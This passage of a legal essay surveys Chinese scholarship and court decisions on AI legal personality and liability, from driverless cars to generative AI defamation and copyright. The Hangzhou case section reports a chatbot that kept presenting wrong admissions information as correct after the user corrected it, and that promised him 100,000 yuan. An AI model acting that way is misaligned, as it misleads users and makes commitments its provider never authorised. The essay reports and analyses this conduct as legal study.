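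Yuan makes the exception the starting point. This deals with an obvious danger of AI personality, that a manufacturer could hide behind a machine with no money. It also removes the main advantage that personality gives the investors in a company. Feng Jue observes in a footnote that companies with a single shareholder pool nobody's capital, and that the law restrains their separate status by allowing creditors to pierce the veil. Feng Jue takes this as evidence that other rules will curb a separation of assets that only limits liability. A driverless car has no investors pooling capital in it either, so Yuan's rule is sensible, but the better it works, the less reason there is to create the veil.

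Legal personality could still serve a purpose if piercing is only the court's first step and, as Weaver proposes, the AI is liable when the court finds no responsible human being. Weaver gives a reason to expect such cases. He thinks people have a duty to supervise AI that improves their performance at work, such as a surgical system, but not AI that mainly makes life convenient. A passenger who buys a car in order not to drive would then have no duty to watch the road.

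Chinese law leaves a smaller gap here than Weaver's argument implies, because a pedestrian can already recover damages without proving fault. Collisions between motor vehicles are harder because Article 76 bases liability on fault. If a driverless car with a blameless owner runs into another car, there may be no one whose fault the police can record. Treating the car as a driver would fill that gap, but so would a rule that counts the car's driving errors as its owner's, and that rule would not require the car to have personality, property or a veil.

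A principle about who answers for harm does not decide whether an AI can own a copyright or make a contract. Yuan lists capacity for rights and intellectual property among the problems to solve, and the article's keywords include smart contracts, which software carries out automatically. Personality might be more useful for these questions than for accidents. Feng Jue notes that the European Parliament had in mind robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties, a condition that researchers tend to overlook. Feng argues that the automatic contracts of the time fell well short of a machine choosing its partners and negotiating terms. AI agents have since made that less far-fetched. But a seller who receives an order from an agent mainly needs to know whether its user must pay, and the law can bind the user without making the agent a person.

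## Liability for generative AI, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yuan turned from cars to AI systems that generate text and images. The harm these systems cause is seldom physical. A typical victim is a person falsely accused of a crime in a chatbot's answer, or a company whose cartoon character an image generator reproduces. Unlike a car accident, this kind of harm has no compulsory insurance to cover it and no police report that divides the blame.

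Yuan's 2023 article, *生成式人工智能的责任能力研究*, concerns liability capacity. The title doesn't indicate whether he thinks generative AI has this capacity fully, partly or not at all, but his 2017 argument suggests partly. ChatGPT is hard to classify under either meaning of the term. If liability capacity depends on the means to pay, ChatGPT has none because OpenAI collects the subscriptions, though insurance could provide some. If it depends on understanding, the evidence conflicts, because a chatbot can explain defamation law correctly and then make a defamatory statement in its next answer.

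An article on criminal law, *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* (2024), goes much further. It accepts that ChatGPT is still weak AI, but argues that such systems could be criminally responsible without being human or alive, or having a brain. It adds that they may be subject to moral as well as natural laws, as people are, and so may have free will. Answering such objections shows at most that a machine could have free will. Compensation doesn't require free will anyway, since companies pay damages without having it.

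### From the machine to the companies

In *生成式人工智能治理的法律回应* (2024), Yuan argues that generative AI has acquired human-like reasoning and conduct, and that existing law can no longer handle the problems it causes in intellectual property, criminal law and the use of data. He uses the term 行为能力, which in civil law means capacity for conduct. In that sense, the claim repeats the basis of his 2017 argument for AI personality. But he also calls generative AI a tool of production, and the journal's English abstract uses only the phrase "behavioral ability". He may mean only that the software can do things people do, which few of his critics would dispute.

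In the newer part of his argument, Yuan thinks private technology capital is becoming the real power in digital space, while governance focuses on algorithms and neglects the duties of the responsible parties. He wants a complete framework of these duties, with lawyers working on it in advance so that good rules help the industry develop.

This fits his rule of piercing the AI veil but fits AI legal personality less well, because a product that can owe debts gives companies that already have too much power another way to shift their liabilities.

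### What the Interim Measures require

Providers already had a list of duties by then. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and they count as a provider anyone who offers such a service, even through a programming interface. Cheng Xiao (2026), in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, an article on AI and damage to reputation, sets out the main duties:

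- **Training data.** Providers must take effective steps to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.
- **Labelling.** They must write clear rules for the people who label data, supervise them and check samples of their work.
- **Output.** They must not generate false and harmful information that the law prohibits. They must also guard against discrimination and respect other people's reputation and other rights.
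- **Illegal content.** When they find it, they must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report it to the authorities.

Xu Wei (2025) adds in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, a study of damages, that providers must use data and base models from lawful sources. They must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities before opening a service to the public.

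Yuan's complaint about algorithms is only partly right. China wrote separate rules for recommendation algorithms and for "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes, and much of the Interim Measures concerns how to build a model. But all of these rules place the duties on companies. The Measures have no compensation scheme, so courts have to find one in the Civil Code.

China still had no general AI law by June 2026, the date of *中國人工智能立法*, but scholars had written drafts. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated one that law professors had published in March 2024. Xu Wei reports that this draft would presume fault when "critical" AI causes harm, so the defendant would have to prove it was careful, while victims would have to prove fault in other cases. A second draft, the Model AI Law 2.0, presumes fault whether or not the AI is "critical".

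### Whose act is the output?

Under the Civil Code, an internet platform is normally liable for what its users post only if it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing, or if it failed to act after the victim notified it. Cheng argues that the provider of a chatbot cannot claim this protection, because a generative system produces new content instead of passing on what other people wrote. The provider also chose the data, the labels and the training method, so it has real control over the output, and the law obliges it to prevent false and harmful content. Cheng concludes that the output is the provider's own act.

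The alternative is that the output belongs to the AI. Cheng cites Yuan's 2017 article as an example of the view that AI should have legal personality, and rejects that view. He argues that AI cannot be a person in the way human beings are, because it has nothing like a human mind, or in the way companies are, because it has no property and no mechanism for forming an intention. A legislature could give AI property, as the 2019 schemes for cars tried to do. The missing intention is a harder problem for Yuan, as Feng Jie's comparison with company charters showed.

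Treating the output as the provider's act doesn't make the provider liable for every error. Suppose a user asks whether a certain actor has been punished for tax evasion, and the chatbot falsely answers yes. Since someone other than the actor has read the answer, it can damage the actor's reputation. (If the actor had asked the question, Cheng would normally find no publication and so no such damage.) The provider is at fault if it broke a legal duty meant to prevent false output. If it met all its duties, the court asks whether it could have prevented the error with the technology of the time. Cheng expects more of the provider when web search is on, because it is then partly repeating other people's information. It should give genuine links to its sources, and a link to a nonexistent page is enough to show carelessness.

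Cheng treats the output as the provider's act because the provider controls the system, and excuses the provider because that control is limited. These positions are consistent, since a company can control how it builds a system without controlling each sentence the system produces. But if the provider was careful, the actor gets no damages and can only demand that the provider stop the falsehood, which requires no proof of fault.

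Yang Xianbin gives the provider a smaller share of the liability. Yang treats the provider as both a producer of content and the manager of a platform, with a duty to review the content that passes through it. A provider that fails in this duty normally owes only supplementary liability (补充责任), meaning the direct wrongdoer pays first and the provider covers an appropriate part of the shortfall, which it can then recover from the wrongdoer. If the provider knew or should have known about the infringement, it is jointly liable and may also owe punitive damages.

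Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write a libel, owes the victim 50,000 yuan and can pay only 20,000. The provider might then owe some or all of the remaining 30,000. But the provider's liability only supplements the user's, and the person who asked an innocent question about the actor's taxes did nothing wrong, so there is no user liability to supplement. Yuan could treat the AI, with its limited personality, as the direct wrongdoer in that case. Cheng's solution is simpler because it treats the provider as the direct wrongdoer.

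Some cases do have an obvious human wrongdoer. Cheng reports one from the Beijing Internet Court in which a user used AI software to turn an acquaintance's WeChat profile photograph into a sexualised cartoon, then sent it to a photography group they both belonged to. The court called the software a tool and held the user liable for damaging the acquaintance's reputation.

Zhu Xiaofeng's *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (2026), on false personal information, also starts from fault, but presumes it in cases of infringement by a processor of personal information. When nobody can tell whether the provider or the user caused a false statement, Zhu borrows the Civil Code's rule on objects that fall from buildings. Under that rule, if a falling object injures a passer-by and nobody can identify who dropped it, the occupants who might have done so compensate the victim. Zhu would likewise have the provider and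 the user compensate the victim of the false statement.

Like Yuan's chain for driverless cars, this spreads the loss among the people connected with the machine without making the machine a legal person. It is hard on users, though, because providers often keep records of conversations and can usually check what a user typed, whereas nobody records who was standing at which window.

### How much a victim can expect

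Xu Wei, who has argued elsewhere that providers should be liable without fault, thinks damages should be low because the provider is usually careless at worst and only one user at a time sees the output. It is also very hard to calculate what one false statement cost the victim or earned the provider, so judges will mostly have to estimate. Xu would like the law to set a range of fixed sums for violations of privacy, reputation and similar rights, to help victims who cannot prove their loss.

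Xu would rule out damages for mental distress in most cases, and would not hold the provider liable for harm that others cause by spreading the output. Xu would instead have the provider send a correction to the users who saw the false statement, if it can identify them at reasonable cost. Victims could also claim for future harm, but only if the system is likely to generate the same content again.

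Xu admits that this favours providers. Many people each suffer a little harm and few of them sue, so damages give a provider little reason to improve its system. Xu would therefore have regulators impose penalties as well. In a 2024 article, Yuan similarly argues that a company with real power over digital space is unlikely to change its conduct because of a few small damages awards.

Low awards make sense for an invented scandal that one person read, but much less sense in an American case Xu cites. A user of Character.AI, a service offering conversations with fictional characters, shot himself after talking to one of them for about a year.

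### Ultraman and the chatbot's promise

In the first Chinese award against a provider, case (2024)粤0192民初113号, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable for copyright infringement because its service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, including the plaintiff's costs. Xu suspects that even this small sum was partly a punishment, if the service had generated only a few such pictures.

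Jiang and Wu, in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, describe the judgment as the first in the world on whether a provider is liable for copyright infringement in generated content. They criticise the court for not deciding whether the generated pictures could be copyrighted. This omission seems less important than they suggest, since a picture can copy Ultraman whether or not it is copyrighted.

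Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes a different kind of Ultraman dispute, in which users uploaded pictures of the character to a platform and trained models that produced lookalikes. The court held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement. The user's role in producing the image therefore affects the kind of liability the provider faces, as Yang Xianbin's scheme would suggest.

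The Hangzhou Internet Court has since dealt with a case about a chatbot that offered compensation for its mistakes. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at the firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes the case. In 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received wrong information about a campus. He tried to correct it, but the chatbot still presented the information as correct. Its answers also stated that he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

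The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Liang dates the decision to January 2026, but the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment was in effect.

The court held that AI is not a civil subject, so the chatbot could not make a binding declaration of its own. Its promise did not bind the provider either, because the chatbot was not the provider's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the provider had programmed it to offer compensation. The court also thought the user could not reasonably rely on such a statement because the output of these systems is so uncertain.

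The court applied fault liability to the wrong information. It classed generative AI as a service because its quality is not standardised and stable enough to inspect like a product's. It also feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. According to CTILS, the Interim Measures require providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy but do not require every answer to be correct. This provider had displayed clear warnings, completed the required security filings and used the safeguards usual in the industry, so it was not at fault. The user also had not shown any actual harm. The court said it would expect more from services for health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

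Yuan's limited legal personality for AI would have removed the court's first reason for rejecting the promise. The court would have had to decide whether promising 100,000 yuan was within the AI's restricted capacity, as it would for a ten-year-old. A child's promise of that size needs a guardian's approval, and if the provider acted as guardian, it would hardly have approved this one. Even if the promise bound the AI, the AI would have no money to pay. Liability insurance pays for harm, which the user had not shown.

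The remaining option is piercing the veil, which Yuan proposed as a principle for attributing responsibility. It does not obviously extend to debts that an AI takes on by agreement. If it did, a provider would have to honour whatever a user could persuade its chatbot to promise; otherwise, the user would have a valid claim against an AI with no money. The court's approach avoids both results.

The claim about the wrong information shows another limit of the veil. Piercing it would lead the court to the provider, whose identity was already known. The court had to decide how careful the provider should have been, and the AI's legal personality doesn't help with that.

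### Personality after ChatGPT

Generative AI also revived the argument over legal personality. In *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考*, Sun Na (2024) proposes treating AI as a person with limited capacity for conduct, under the rules for guardians and wards. Sun finds existing theories inconsistent, including one that would restrict AI's status, though Sun's own proposal seems close to Yuan's. Sun bases it on the ability of large models to think, understand and interact, and on the growth of their parameter counts towards the scale of the human brain. Size is a poor reason, because an elephant's brain has more neurons than a human's and the law still treats elephants as objects.

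Making the provider a guardian could help victims, because under the Civil Code a guardian is liable even after supervising the ward properly, although a court may reduce the amount. A victim who had suffered a real loss could then recover something even from a careful provider, which fault liability does not allow. Making providers liable without fault, as Xu Wei has proposed, would have the same effect.

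Li Sen (2024), in *生成式人工智能客体属性的挑战与回应*, defends AI's status as a legal object and criticises theories that treat it as a "limited subject". Li Sen argues that AI's intelligence does not originate in AI itself, that AI takes no part in the social and practical life required of a subject, and that recognising it as one would erode human dignity. Li Ling, Bai and Xiong likewise hold that only human beings have dignity and can bear moral and legal responsibility.

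The appeal to dignity is a strong reply to the claim that AI deserves personality, but a weaker one to Yuan's functional argument, which rests on the comparison with companies. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* shares the critics' human-centred premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that the law creates subjects to serve human interests, and that making AI a fictional subject, within limits, would serve those interests by promoting efficiency and order.

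Unlike companies, chatbots hold conversations. When a chatbot apologises and makes promises, people can come to treat it as a person, and legal personality might encourage this. China has national rules for services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to sustain an emotional relationship. According to a University of Cologne blog on AI regulation, the rules list seven kinds of prohibited conduct and exclude customer service, work assistance and education that involve no such relationship. They address the machine's resemblance to a person by regulating the service, which is closer to Yuan's 2024 position than to his 2017 proposal.
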